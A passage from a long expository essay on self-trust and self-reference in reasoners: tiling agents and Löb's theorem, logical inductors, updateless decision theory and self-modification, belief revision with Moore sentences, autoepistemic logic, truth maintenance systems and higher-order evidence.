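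One partial fix uses an endless series of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, …, in which each system trusts the next one instead of itself. The simplest version fails because S₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in S₁ by adding one to every index. If S₀ trusts S₁, it therefore also trusts itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add the condition that Sₙ trusts Sₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Each agent can check its own number by calculation and then approve a successor that uses the next system. But to shift all the indices, S₀ would have to prove that every number passes the check. This amounts to proving that ZF is consistent, which S₀ is too weak to do.

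With this condition the series can continue forever without losing strength, but the agents come to believe that ZF is inconsistent. S₀ can reason that if every number passed the check, it could trust itself, and a contradiction would follow. It therefore proves that some number fails the check, which can happen only if ZF is inconsistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ZF is consistent, so the agents gain trust in their successors by accepting a statement that is almost certainly false.

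### Trust in one's own degrees of belief

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recall in *Understanding Trust* (2025). A reasoner with degrees of belief might therefore hope to trust itself by a principle called Rational Reflection. Write Cr(A) for the ideally rational degree of belief in A, and Cr(A | B) for the rational degree of belief in A on the supposition that B is true. The principle is:

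Cr(A | Cr(A) = r) = r

Many philosophers reject this principle. Adam Elga's objection is that learning that r was the rational degree of belief is itself new information, and taking it into account may move the reasoner's belief away from r. The objection does not apply when r is 0, because conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, shows that even this case leads to a paradox. In standard probability theory it is equivalent to:

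Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0

A rational reasoner gives no credence to "A is true, and the rational degree of belief in A is 0". That seems as undeniable as the rule that one shouldn't believe "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Let L₀ be a sentence provably equivalent to "Cr(L₀) = 0", where Cr(L₀) is the rational degree of belief in L₀.

1. By the principle, the conjunction "L₀ and Cr(L₀) = 0" has credence 0.
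2. The second half of the conjunction is equivalent to L₀, so "L₀ and L₀" has credence 0.
3. "L₀ and L₀" is equivalent to L₀, so Cr(L₀) = 0.
4. This is equivalent to L₀, so the argument has proved L₀.
5. A sentence with a proof does not have credence 0, which contradicts line 3.

The argument uses neither excluded middle nor proof by contradiction, so a logic that blocks the liar paradox by restricting those rules does not automatically block this argument. Each way out that Schechter considers has drawbacks. A reasoner can give up the principle, but the principle is so weak that rejecting it would leave little of the idea that rational beliefs should fit one's view of what is rational. It can deny that L₀ has a rational credence, as a follower of Kripke might, but must then accept that some apparently meaningful sentences have none. It can divide credences into levels as Tarski divided truth,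 with the same drawbacks. Accepting the contradiction is less promising, because a variant of the argument modelled on Curry's paradox gives every sentence a credence of 1.

Alternatively, a reasoner might satisfy the principle without being able to use it as a premise in proofs, which would block line 4. Schechter replies that defenders of such principles regard them as conceptual truths, and that the paradox needs only a positive credence in the principle. Suppose a reasoner is certain that it gives equivalent sentences the same credence. If it satisfies the principle for L₀, its credence in L₀ is 0. Since the principle implies L₀, the reasoner must also give the principle credence 0. In much the same way, a reasoner that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and reflective.

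Logical inductors obtain a workable form of self-trust by consulting their later beliefs with limited precision. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* first shows that the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day, with an error that shrinks towards 0. This falls short of trust, because a reasoner could give a sentence a probability of ½ today and be sure that its later self will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability would still be ½.

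A better requirement is that if the reasoner supposes its later probability for a sentence will be above p, it should now give the sentence a probability of at least p. This requirement fails for a sentence X equivalent to "My later probability for X is below p". On the supposition that the later probability is above p, X is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near 0. The supposition contains information about X that the reasoner's later self does not take into account.

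The self-trust theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, rises in a straight line to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 beyond that. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let E be the reasoner's expectation today. The theorem states that, with an error that vanishes as the days pass,

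E([φ] × w) ≥ p × E(w)

In the market, w can be read as the number of shares in φ that an order buys on the later day. If p is 0.8, the order buys nothing unless the price is above 80 cents, and it buys a full share only if the price is clearly above that. The theorem implies that the reasoner expects those shares to pay at least 80 cents each on average. If the order is for X, any shares it buys will pay nothing, so the reasoner must expect it to buy almost none. This expectation is consistent because the reasoner expects the later price to exceed p by at most a small fraction of δ.

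If the process that supplies a logical inductor's theorems is consistent, the inductor also becomes nearly certain that the process will produce no contradiction within any computable time limit, however fast the limit grows. This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because each prediction covers only a finite period and the inductor never becomes fully certain. As with the self-knowledge theorem, the errors may take a very long time to become small. This result covers only beliefs, so it does not show that a logical inductor would make good decisions or choose to leave its own program unchanged.

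### An agent with no wish to change itself

Demski and colleagues address decisions directly, counting an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

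In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent that has seen heads will refuse, because it can no longer gain anything by paying. If it foresees this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

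One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses responses to every possible observation in a single calculation. If the value of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, then every policy that involves self-modification is matched by an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

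UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent must press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it will choose red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 requires five assumptions.

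| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | A self-modification is worth the same as an ordinary action that looks identical, combined with the later response that the modification would force |
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes exactly one response to some other observation, and cannot force a further modification |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whatever later response belongs to the best pair of responses" as from the best pair it could name |
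| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later response its rule selects also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule |

Suppose that in the morning the agent can overwrite the way it will label a blurred photograph in the evening.

1. By fairness, overwriting is worth the same as an identical-looking ordinary action combined with the label that it would force.
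2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening label.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it takes the best ordinary action and the evening label is whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, this is the label that its own rule will select. The agent already knows that it will follow the rule, so it gains nothing by supposing that it will.
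5. Overwriting is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action by itself.

The agent never has to know which label it will choose, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. This requirement is close to logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's beliefs without calculating. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, where the paradoxes of self-referential probability can arise. And the agent judges everything by its own probabilities, so it could trust itself just as fully if its beliefs were badly mistaken.

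*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace omniscience with learning. If the agent's faith in its later choice is wrong by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε, because the later steps do not magnify the error. The paper also considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns what each combination of responses is worth. Under further conditions, its preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to 0, although it may still want to modify itself in particular rounds.

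One of those conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in the other. In the paper's example, action a yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's response in the other situation, and action b yields 0.8 or 0.1. Action a is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing a is a sign that the other response will be the bad one, and choosing b that it will be the good one, the agent expects 0.2 from a and 0.8 from b, so it chooses b and the proof fails.

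The agent does not need this condition if it settles for the best result within a restricted set of cases. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can do this without making irreversible modifications by trying each modification's ordinary counterpart instead. An agent that gets only one choice cannot use the second approach, and both approaches still assume that a modification changes a single response.

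An updateless agent also keeps relying on the probabilities it started with. *Coherent Care*, a later essay from the same line of research, calls the need to supply those probabilities a real drawback of the theory. Logical induction does not remove this drawback, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that the general conjecture that updateless agents would choose to remain updateless is probably false. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only agents that meet its five assumptions.

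### Whether an agent needs to prove its own soundness

Most people and programs revise their methods without proof that their reasoning is sound. Even if S could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its consistency. Anyone who doubts S needs evidence from elsewhere, such as its past record or a check by a different system.

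Many useful changes don't require general self-trust either. Suppose a program could replace a slow method of sorting its list of photographs with a faster one. It can prove that both methods always produce the same order, and this proof is about sorting, not about the program's soundness. An agent can also choose successors that are easy to verify or test.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a reason to want more than testing. If each self-modification carries a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications is about 63%. The original designer also can't inspect the thousandth successor in detail, so some general argument has to cover the whole series. A proof can remove the separate risk at each step, but only if its axioms describe the world correctly and its definition of "safe" captures what the designer meant. An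 error in either could affect every generation at once.

The announcement concedes that its agents are very far from how a realistic AI would work. It compares them to a theoretical chess player with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build such a player, but its design shows that the designer understands the problem. A commenter replies that an advanced AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one design is unlikely to be relevant.

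Another commenter identifies a kind of self-trust that ordinary agents do need. Unless it follows a fixed rule, an agent that seeks information must expect the information to improve its later decisions. If a reasoner is unsure about photograph 17 and takes an hour to get a sharper one, it is relying on its later self to read the new photograph sensibly. It needs only a reasonable expectation about that one later verdict, which it can base on how well it has labelled sharp photographs before.

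## How to revise beliefs that are about one's own beliefs

When a reasoner gets a sharper copy of photograph 17 and labels the animal for the first time, it changes both its beliefs about the animal and the facts about its beliefs. If it believed "I have no opinion about photograph 17", that belief was true until the new copy arrived and is now false, although nobody has offered evidence against it. The standard theory of belief revision was designed for beliefs about an outside world that stays the same while the reasoner revises its beliefs.

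### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published this theory in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it as the dominant one. It represents a reasoner by its belief set, which contains everything the reasoner believes together with all the logical consequences. The reasoner can expand the set by adding a statement and keeping everything else, or contract it by giving a statement up. It can also revise the set, which means adding a statement while staying consistent and changing as little as possible. Three of the postulates for revision matter here:

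- **Success:** after revising by A, the reasoner believes A.
- **Preservation:** if A is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner keeps all of them.
- **Consistency:** if A is not itself contradictory, the new beliefs are consistent.

Suppose the reasoner believes that photograph 17 shows a cat. If it learns that the photograph is from Lund, it adds the new fact and keeps its belief. If it learns instead that the animal is a dog, it has to give up that belief.

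### Why ordinary learning already causes trouble

Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, give a simple case. You toss a coin and don't look at it, so you have no opinion about whether it landed heads, and you know that you have none. Then you look and see heads. By success, you now believe that the coin landed heads. Heads was consistent with everything you believed before, so by preservation you also keep all your old beliefs, including "I do not believe that it landed heads". You end up believing "The coin landed heads, and I do not believe that it did".

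In *Reflective Modalities and Theory Change* (1989), Fuhrmann turned this into a theorem about fully introspective belief sets, which contain "I accept A" whenever they contain A, and "I do not accept A" whenever they do not. The theorem also uses the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, which treats revising by A as giving up "not A" and then adding A. Suppose a consistent belief set contains neither A nor "not A".

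1. By introspection, it contains "I do not accept A".
2. The reasoner begins its revision by giving up "not A". It never believed "not A", so nothing changes.
3. It then adds A and keeps everything else, including "I do not accept A".
4. The new set contains A, so by introspection it also contains "I accept A".
5. The new set is therefore inconsistent, which the consistency postulate forbids.

Fuhrmann's original version concerns what the reasoner regards as seriously possible, meaning anything its beliefs don't rule out. The proof also works for "I assert A" or "A is true according to my beliefs", as long as the belief set is always correct about such statements.

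Levi responded by putting judgements about a belief set in a separate, higher set, much as Tarski put truth in a higher language. Fuhrmann calls this "a rather desperate move" and gives up the Levi identity instead. To revise by A, Fuhrmann's reasoner removes the statement "I do not accept A". A fully introspective set without that statement must contain A, so the reasoner comes to believe A by removing a belief about itself.

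In *DDL Unlimited*, Lindström and Rabinowicz consider a gentler version, which they call cautious expansion. The reasoner first gives up the belief "I do not believe A", then adds A. Between the two steps, it doesn't believe A and has no belief about whether it does, so its introspection is briefly incomplete. They think this is acceptable because giving up "I do not believe A" should not by itself make the reasoner believe A.

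### Gärdenfors's theorem about conditionals

Preservation had already caused a similar problem. Under the Ramsey test, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a reasoner accepts "If A, then B" exactly when it would believe B after revising by A. Gärdenfors showed in 1986 that the test is incompatible with preservation, except in trivial cases. Suppose the reasoner knows only that the animal in photograph 17 is a cat, a dog or a fox.

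1. It learns "The animal is a cat or a dog". If it then learned "The animal is a dog or a fox", preservation would let it keep the first message, and it would conclude that the animal is a dog. By the Ramsey test, it accepts "If the animal is a dog or a fox, it is a dog".
2. Suppose it had learned "The animal is a cat or a fox" instead. By the same reasoning, it would accept "If the animal is a dog or a fox, it is a fox".
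3. In either case, it next learns that the animal is a cat. This is consistent with its beliefs, so it keeps the conditional it had.
4. In AGM both routes lead to the same belief set, because "The animal is a cat" implies both of the earlier messages. That set therefore contains both conditionals.
5. If the reasoner now learns that the animal is a dog or a fox after all, it must believe that the animal is both.

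Lindström and Rabinowicz explain why the two results are alike. A conditional that the reasoner accepts by the Ramsey test reflects how it is disposed to change its mind, just as "I do not believe that the coin landed heads" reflects what it currently believes. New information can change either one without contradicting anything the reasoner believed about the world. Preservation also fails in the coin example, which involves no conditionals, and this counts against Gärdenfors's preference for keeping preservation and dropping the Ramsey test. In *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic*, Lindström and Rabinowicz (1997) propose a natural compromise, which is to require preservation only for beliefs that are not about beliefs.

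### True statements that nobody can learn and then believe

Restricting preservation does not save success. Suppose it is raining, you have no opinion about the weather, and a friend sends you this message:

"It is raining, and you do not believe that it is raining."

Suppose you receive a true message of the form "p, and you don't believe p." You can learn p from it, but once you believe p, the second half becomes false. Philosophers call such statements Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore. The statement is consistent, since it describes your situation before the message arrived. The problem arises only if you are required to believe it afterwards.

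Lindström and Rabinowicz show how restrictive this requirement is. Suppose that a reasoner can revise by any statement, that it satisfies success, and that revising by a truth never makes it inconsistent. Suppose also that if it is consistent and believes that it doesn't believe something, it is right. Now let p be any truth that it doesn't believe. Then "p, and I do not believe p" is true, so the reasoner can revise by it and remain consistent. By success, it then believes both p and that it doesn't believe p. The second belief must be right, so it doesn't believe p, which is a contradiction. The assumptions can therefore hold together only if the reasoner already believes every truth. Neither cautious expansion nor Fuhrmann's rule avoids this problem, because no consistent and fully introspective belief set contains a Moore sentence.

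The word "I" matters in these examples. Lindström and Rabinowicz describe Smith, an amnesiac who doesn't remember being Smith. Smith can believe "It is raining, and Smith does not believe that it is" without being irrational. A program that reads its own log without recognising it as its own would be in the same position.

### Marking which state a belief describes

One repair is to record which moment a belief is about. Enqvist and Olsson describe a simple version by the economist Giacomo Bonanno, in which each belief operator carries a time. Let B₀ mean "you believe before the message", let B₁ mean "you believe after the message", and let r be "It is raining". The friend's message is

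r ∧ ¬B₀r

and after you read it, success gives

B₁(r ∧ ¬B₀r)

In words, you now believe that it is raining and that you didn't believe so before, which is correct and ordinary. In the coin example, you likewise keep your earlier belief, as preservation requires, but you keep it as "I did not believe, before looking, that the coin landed heads". Thomason's reasoner avoided a contradiction about sentence G in the same way, by writing "at noon" in its records.

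Lindström and Rabinowicz reach the same result without clock times. In their semantics, a statement is true or false relative to both the state in which the reasoner holds its beliefs and the state those beliefs are about. Success and preservation then hold without restriction, but they concern what the reasoner believes, after revising, about its state before revising.

This is also the weakness of the approach, because the rules determine your new beliefs about the old state, and you usually need beliefs about the new one. Beliefs about the weather are easy to carry over, since reading a report doesn't affect the rain, and Lindström and Rabinowicz propose principles for doing so. Beliefs about your own beliefs are harder, since reading the report can change what you believe. Afterward you should still believe that you believe the earth is round, but no longer that you have no opinion about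 the rain. Lindström and Rabinowicz give no general rule for deciding which of these beliefs to keep.

### Dropping success

A second repair uses dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics for modelling how information changes what agents know and believe. It represents your beliefs as the set of situations you consider possible. A truthful public announcement deletes every situation in which the announcement was false. The rain example has two situations.

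1. Before the message, you consider both rain and dry weather possible, so you do not believe that it is raining.
2. The friend's message is true in the rainy situation and false in the dry one.
3. You delete the dry situation, leaving only the rainy one.
4. You now believe that it is raining, so the message is false in the only situation left.

You have used everything in the message and reached a consistent state, but you don't believe the message, so success fails. It fails only for statements of this kind. Enqvist and Olsson note that success and preservation still hold in such logics for plain facts like r. Contrary to the usual assumption, a law that holds for plain facts need not hold for every statement put in their place.

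An announcement can be useful even if hearing it makes it false. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) recounts a puzzle in which players a and b hold consecutive natural numbers and each sees only their own. Suppose a holds 1, b holds 2, and a referee announces "Neither of you knows the other's number". If b held 0, b would know that a held 1, so the announcement rules out 0. Player a then knows that b holds 2, and the announcement is no longer true. If a says that they now know b's number, b can work out that a holds 1, because if a held 3, a would still not know whether b held 2 or 4.

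Enqvist and Olsson argue that the two repairs are essentially the same, since both separate the state the information describes from the state it produces. They support this with translations between the logics that preserve valid inferences. The repairs still differ in practice for a reasoner that keeps a log, because the basic logic of announcements has no past tense. With that logic, you can act on your friend's message but cannot record that it was true when it arrived.

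Krister Segerberg, who developed the logic that Lindström and Rabinowicz extend, kept a single state and redefined revision so that learning p means adding "p, and I believe p". Moore sentences then become "blindspots", meaning that revising by one leads to inconsistency. Enqvist and Olsson object that this definition doesn't describe the many reasoners who adopt a belief without considering that they have adopted it. The definition also gives you no sensible way to respond to your friend's message, although the message is true and informative.

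Success may be better suited to supposing than to learning. Bonanno argues that one can read AGM as a theory of what a reasoner believes would be true if A were true. You can suppose that it is raining and that you don't believe it, and work out that you would leave home without an umbrella. Supposing this does not make you believe that it is raining, so the supposition stays coherent.

### Belief sets that refer to themselves

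The reasoner so far has started with a belief set and changed it. Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International and not the Moore of the paradox, asked which belief sets a reasoner could settle on if some of its premises mention its own beliefs. Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, proposed autoepistemic logic as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. Let A be the premises, and write Bφ for "I believe φ". A set T is a stable expansion of A if

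T = the logical consequences of A ∪ {Bφ : φ is in T} ∪ {¬Bφ : φ is not in T}

The reasoner guesses a complete belief set, adds to its premises a correct report of what that set does and doesn't contain, and draws all the consequences. The guess is stable if these consequences are exactly the set it guessed. Three theories, each with one premise, behave very differently.

| Premise | If T contains p | If T does not contain p | Stable belief sets |
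|---|---|---|---|
| If I do not believe p, then p | T contains Bp, so the premise does not apply and nothing supports p | T contains ¬Bp, so p follows | none |
| If I believe p, then p | T contains Bp, so p follows | T contains ¬Bp, and nothing supports p | two |
| If I do not believe p, then q | nothing supports p | T contains ¬Bp, so q follows and p does not | one |

Single items on the reasoner's list show the same three patterns. The premise in the top row behaves like item 60 ("The reasoner rejects item 60"), but it looks like an ordinary rule and contains no sentence that refers to itself. With the premise in the middle row, the reasoner may believe p only because it believes p. Later researchers proposed stricter definitions to exclude such belief sets.

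The premise in the bottom row is the useful kind. Let p be "Someone has complained about label 17" and let q be "Label 17 stands". The reasoner accepts the label because it knows of no complaint. If it later adds p to its premises, q no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (Gelfond, 1987) proves that every stratified theory has exactly one stable expansion. Roughly, a theory is stratified if its statements can be arranged in layers so that each conclusion depends only on beliefs about statements in lower layers. A designer can check this by reading the premises, but cannot use rules that refer to their own layer, a restriction similar to the one Tarski's levels impose.

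### A program that remembers its reasons

The definition of a stable expansion gives no method for updating one. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle 1979) describes a program for this kind of task. The program labels a statement "in" if it belongs to the current set of beliefs and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason for a statement has one list of statements that must be in and another of statements that must be out for the reason to hold. The program also records which other labels each label depends on.

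Suppose that the program has these reasons:

- "Photograph 17 shows pointed ears": no conditions.
- "The animal is a cat": pointed ears must be in, and "An expert has objected" must be out.
- "Photograph 17 belongs in the cat album": "The animal is a cat" must be in.

The statements about the ears, the cat and the album are "in" (believed), and "An expert has objected" is "out" (not believed). Then an expert objects, which gives the program an unconditional reason to believe "An expert has objected". *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) sets out Doyle's procedure step by step.

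1. The program checks whether the statement is already in, or whether some condition of the new reason fails. In either case it would stop. Here it continues.
2. It follows its records to find every label that rests on the objection being out, directly or indirectly. These are the labels of the cat and the album.
3. It marks the objection, the cat and the album "unknown".
4. It assigns every label that the reasons now force. The objection is in, so the cat is out, and therefore the album is out.
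5. If some statements were still unknown, it would choose labels for them, treating unknown statements as out when it needs to.

The program never rechecks the label on the ears, because that label doesn't depend on the objection. Beck adds a procedure for deleting a reason, so if the expert withdraws the objection, the program labels the cat and the album "in" again.

Doyle's program also requires a non-circular argument for every statement it labels "in" (believed). A statement whose only reason is that it is in therefore stays "out" (not believed), whereas autoepistemic logic allows the reasoner to believe such a statement. More than one labelling may still be acceptable. In one of Beck's examples, a requires b to be in, b requires c to be out, and c requires a to be out. Either a and b are in, or only c is.

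Other loops have no acceptable labelling. Suppose the designer adds two sensible-looking rules: a label stands if no review of it is pending, and a review is pending if the label stands. If the label stands, a review is pending, so the label loses its only reason. If it doesn't stand, no review is pending, so it should stand. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure never stops on a loop of this form. It first sets both statements to unknown, and no label is forced. It then guesses that no review is pending and marks the label as standing. This gives the review a valid reason, but marking it in would undermine the label, which depends on the review being out. The program resets both to unknown and tries again. Starting with the review leads to the same reset. A revision sequence would also go round such a loop forever, but as part of the analysis rather than because a program has hung.

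The program fails differently on the shortest loop, a statement whose only condition is that it must itself be out. The program marks the statement in, records it as its own support, and stops with an unacceptable labelling. A simple test would catch this case, but Beck notes that longer loops need another technique. There is also no easy general check in advance, because deciding whether a network has an acceptable labelling is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

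In *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, Doyle (1983) came to prefer the name "reason maintenance" because it was "less deceptive". The program ensures that its beliefs fit its recorded reasons, not that they are true or even logically consistent. It can label both "The animal is a cat" and "The animal is not a cat" as "in" (believed) if each has a reason. A programmer can mark a combination as a contradiction, and the program then adds new reasons to avoid it, but Beck points out that the original reasons may not support the resulting labels. The program can retract a verdict when the reason for it is removed, but it can't assess whether that reason was good.

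### Finding out that one's own assumptions are false

Truth maintenance works only if the program has recorded the reason that fails, but sometimes the mistake is in something the reasoner never recorded as an assumption. Cignarale and Kuznets study agents in this position. In their version of the number puzzle, a again holds 1 and b holds 2, but a learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1, and b learned that they start at 0. At the outset, a announces "I know your number". To b this is impossible, because a player holding 1 should hesitate between 0 and 2, and a player holding 3 between 2 and 4. Under the announcement rule, b therefore deletes every situation.

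An agent believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible, so b, with no possible situations left, believes every statement. Further announcements can't help, because they only remove situations. Cignarale and Kuznets therefore let the agent build a new set of situations. This requires one model of how things may really be and another of how the other agents see them, with links between the two. Here b can suppose that a starts counting at 1, which explains the announcement and implies that a holds 1.

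Player b can infer from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not what. Player b could also have supposed that a was lying or had misheard the rules, and Cignarale and Kuznets give no algorithm for choosing between these explanations. They do require the two models to fit together. For example, situations that the agent links must agree on the plain facts.

Their other example concerns three children who have been playing in the mud. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. From past experience, all three assume that at least two of them always get muddy. Today only the first child is muddy. She sees two clean foreheads, which is impossible on that assumption, so she revises her beliefs and concludes that she alone is muddy and that the other two still hold the old assumption. Her new beliefs are correct, but her revision doesn't change what the others believe. Each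 of them sees one muddy forehead and one clean one, and concludes that their own must be muddy too. That belief is false but consistent with everything they can see, so neither has a reason to revise it.

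## Which should give way when a conclusion and the assessment of it conflict

A reasoner can reach a true conclusion by good reasoning and still have strong evidence that the reasoning was bad. This is the reverse of the last example, in which the two clean children believe something false and have no reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) gives a standard case. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She is right, and her calculation contains no mistake. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get the right answer only half the time.

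The gauges and maps are first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether she reasoned well about the fuel. If she still believes she has enough but judges that her evidence doesn't justify this belief, she is in a state of epistemic akrasia.

A Moore sentence becomes false once the reasoner believes it, but both beliefs in an akratic pair can stay true, so logic doesn't force Aisha to give up either one. Even if akrasia were banned, she could comply by giving up either her conclusion about the fuel or her assessment of that conclusion.

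### The case for giving up the conclusion

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a drug that ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles. It affects 80% of people, who feel normal but almost always give wrong answers. A volunteer drinks a coffee and solves a practice puzzle: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained the drug.

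The answer is correct, and the premises of the puzzle still entail it. Christensen argues that the volunteer should lose confidence anyway, even if they are immune. Otherwise they could reason, "The drug makes susceptible people get this wrong. I got it right, so I must be immune." Susceptible people could say the same about their wrong answers. None of the premises assumes immunity, so the argument isn't circular in the usual sense, but it relies on the reasoning that the warning puts in doubt. The volunteer must therefore set that reasoning aside, at least in part, which Christensen calls bracketing. A doctor in this position who had worked out the dose for a critically ill patient would have to get someone else to check it.

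Bracketing means giving good evidence less weight than it deserves, and a reasoner can know this in advance. On Sunday, a scientist may be confident that her hypothesis is true if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, whether or not someone drugs her coffee on Monday morning. If she learns on Monday that she got the result and drank the drug, she should not be confident in the hypothesis, though a sober colleague who knows the same facts can be.

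According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly objects that bracketing makes rationality too easy, since someone could botch a calculation, lower their confidence after a warning, and escape all blame for the original mistake. Christensen replies that someone who reasoned correctly throughout is still more rational than someone who recovered from a mistake.

### The case for giving up the assessment

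In *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), Titelbaum defends the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." A rational person can be wrong about the weather because the evidence can mislead, but according to the thesis, nobody can be rationally wrong about what rationality requires. The thesis covers only mistakes that reflection alone could correct, so Aisha could still rationally misremember what her gauges showed.

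The main argument starts from the widely accepted premise that akrasia is never rational.

1. Suppose that a situation requires a reasoner to believe A, but also permits it to believe "I am forbidden to believe A".
2. Then some permitted state of mind includes the belief that A is forbidden.
3. If that state doesn't include a belief in A, it lacks something that the situation requires, so the situation doesn't permit it.
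4. If it does include a belief in A, it is akratic, so again the situation doesn't permit it.
5. Both cases contradict line 2. When a situation requires a belief, it never permits the reasoner to believe that the belief is forbidden.

Testimony seems an obvious way to be rationally misled about rationality. Titelbaum answers with a self-referential example in which rationality requires people to believe whatever an authority tells them, and an authority says, "It is irrational to believe what authorities tell you." Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a belief that they consider irrational, so the rule needs an exception for testimony that contradicts it. Even then, several rules that each have such an exception can undermine one another in a loop, much as two sentences can be paradoxical together though neither refers to itself.

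The five-step argument doesn't by itself show that Aisha should keep her conclusion. A follower of Christensen can accept the argument and say that the warning changes what her situation requires. On that view, her assessment is correct and she must give up her conclusion. Titelbaum also holds that everyone has a justification for the truth about what their situation requires, and that no experience can defeat this justification. Christensen's later paper *Epistemic Akrasia* disputes this, arguing that the mental processes that carry out pure reflection can malfunction like any others, and that even a perfect reasoner can't know by reflection alone that its own processes are working. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) appeals to the platitude that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

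### The case for keeping both

In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* (2020), Lasonen-Aarnio starts from the principle that beliefs should match the evidence. Evidence can mislead about anything, including itself, so it may make p likely while also making it likely that p is unlikely on that evidence. A reasoner that matches both beliefs to the evidence will be akratic, even though each belief is a correct response to the evidence. Coates also argued, in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* (2012), that a reasoner can have sufficient evidence for both a belief and the judgement that the belief is irrational.

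Brian Weatherson gives a moral example. Frances rightly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious wrong, until brilliant professors give her excellent evidence that lying is always immoral. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson holds that she should both lie and believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to act as they advise, so her evidence can't support only the belief.

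Sophie Horowitz objects that keeping both beliefs permits bootstrapping, which means using a method's own results to prove that the method is reliable. Suppose Aisha makes 20 fuel calculations at high altitude and continues to believe every answer. She remembers giving each one, so she can credit herself with 20 correct answers out of 20 and conclude that hypoxia never affected her. A badly impaired pilot could compile the same record. If Aisha's akratic beliefs are fully justified, it is hard to explain why she can't use them as premises in this way.

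Christensen's later paper offers a way to tell the cases apart. Chitra's professors have convinced her that past experience never gives rational support to a belief, although beliefs based on it are usually accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her and that this belief is irrational. Both attitudes seem reasonable given what the professors told her, because the belief's supposed irrationality doesn't suggest that it is false. Aisha's warning is different because hypoxia makes errors about fuel more likely. The possibility of rational akrasia therefore doesn't entitle Aisha to keep her conclusion.

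### The policy defence of the veto

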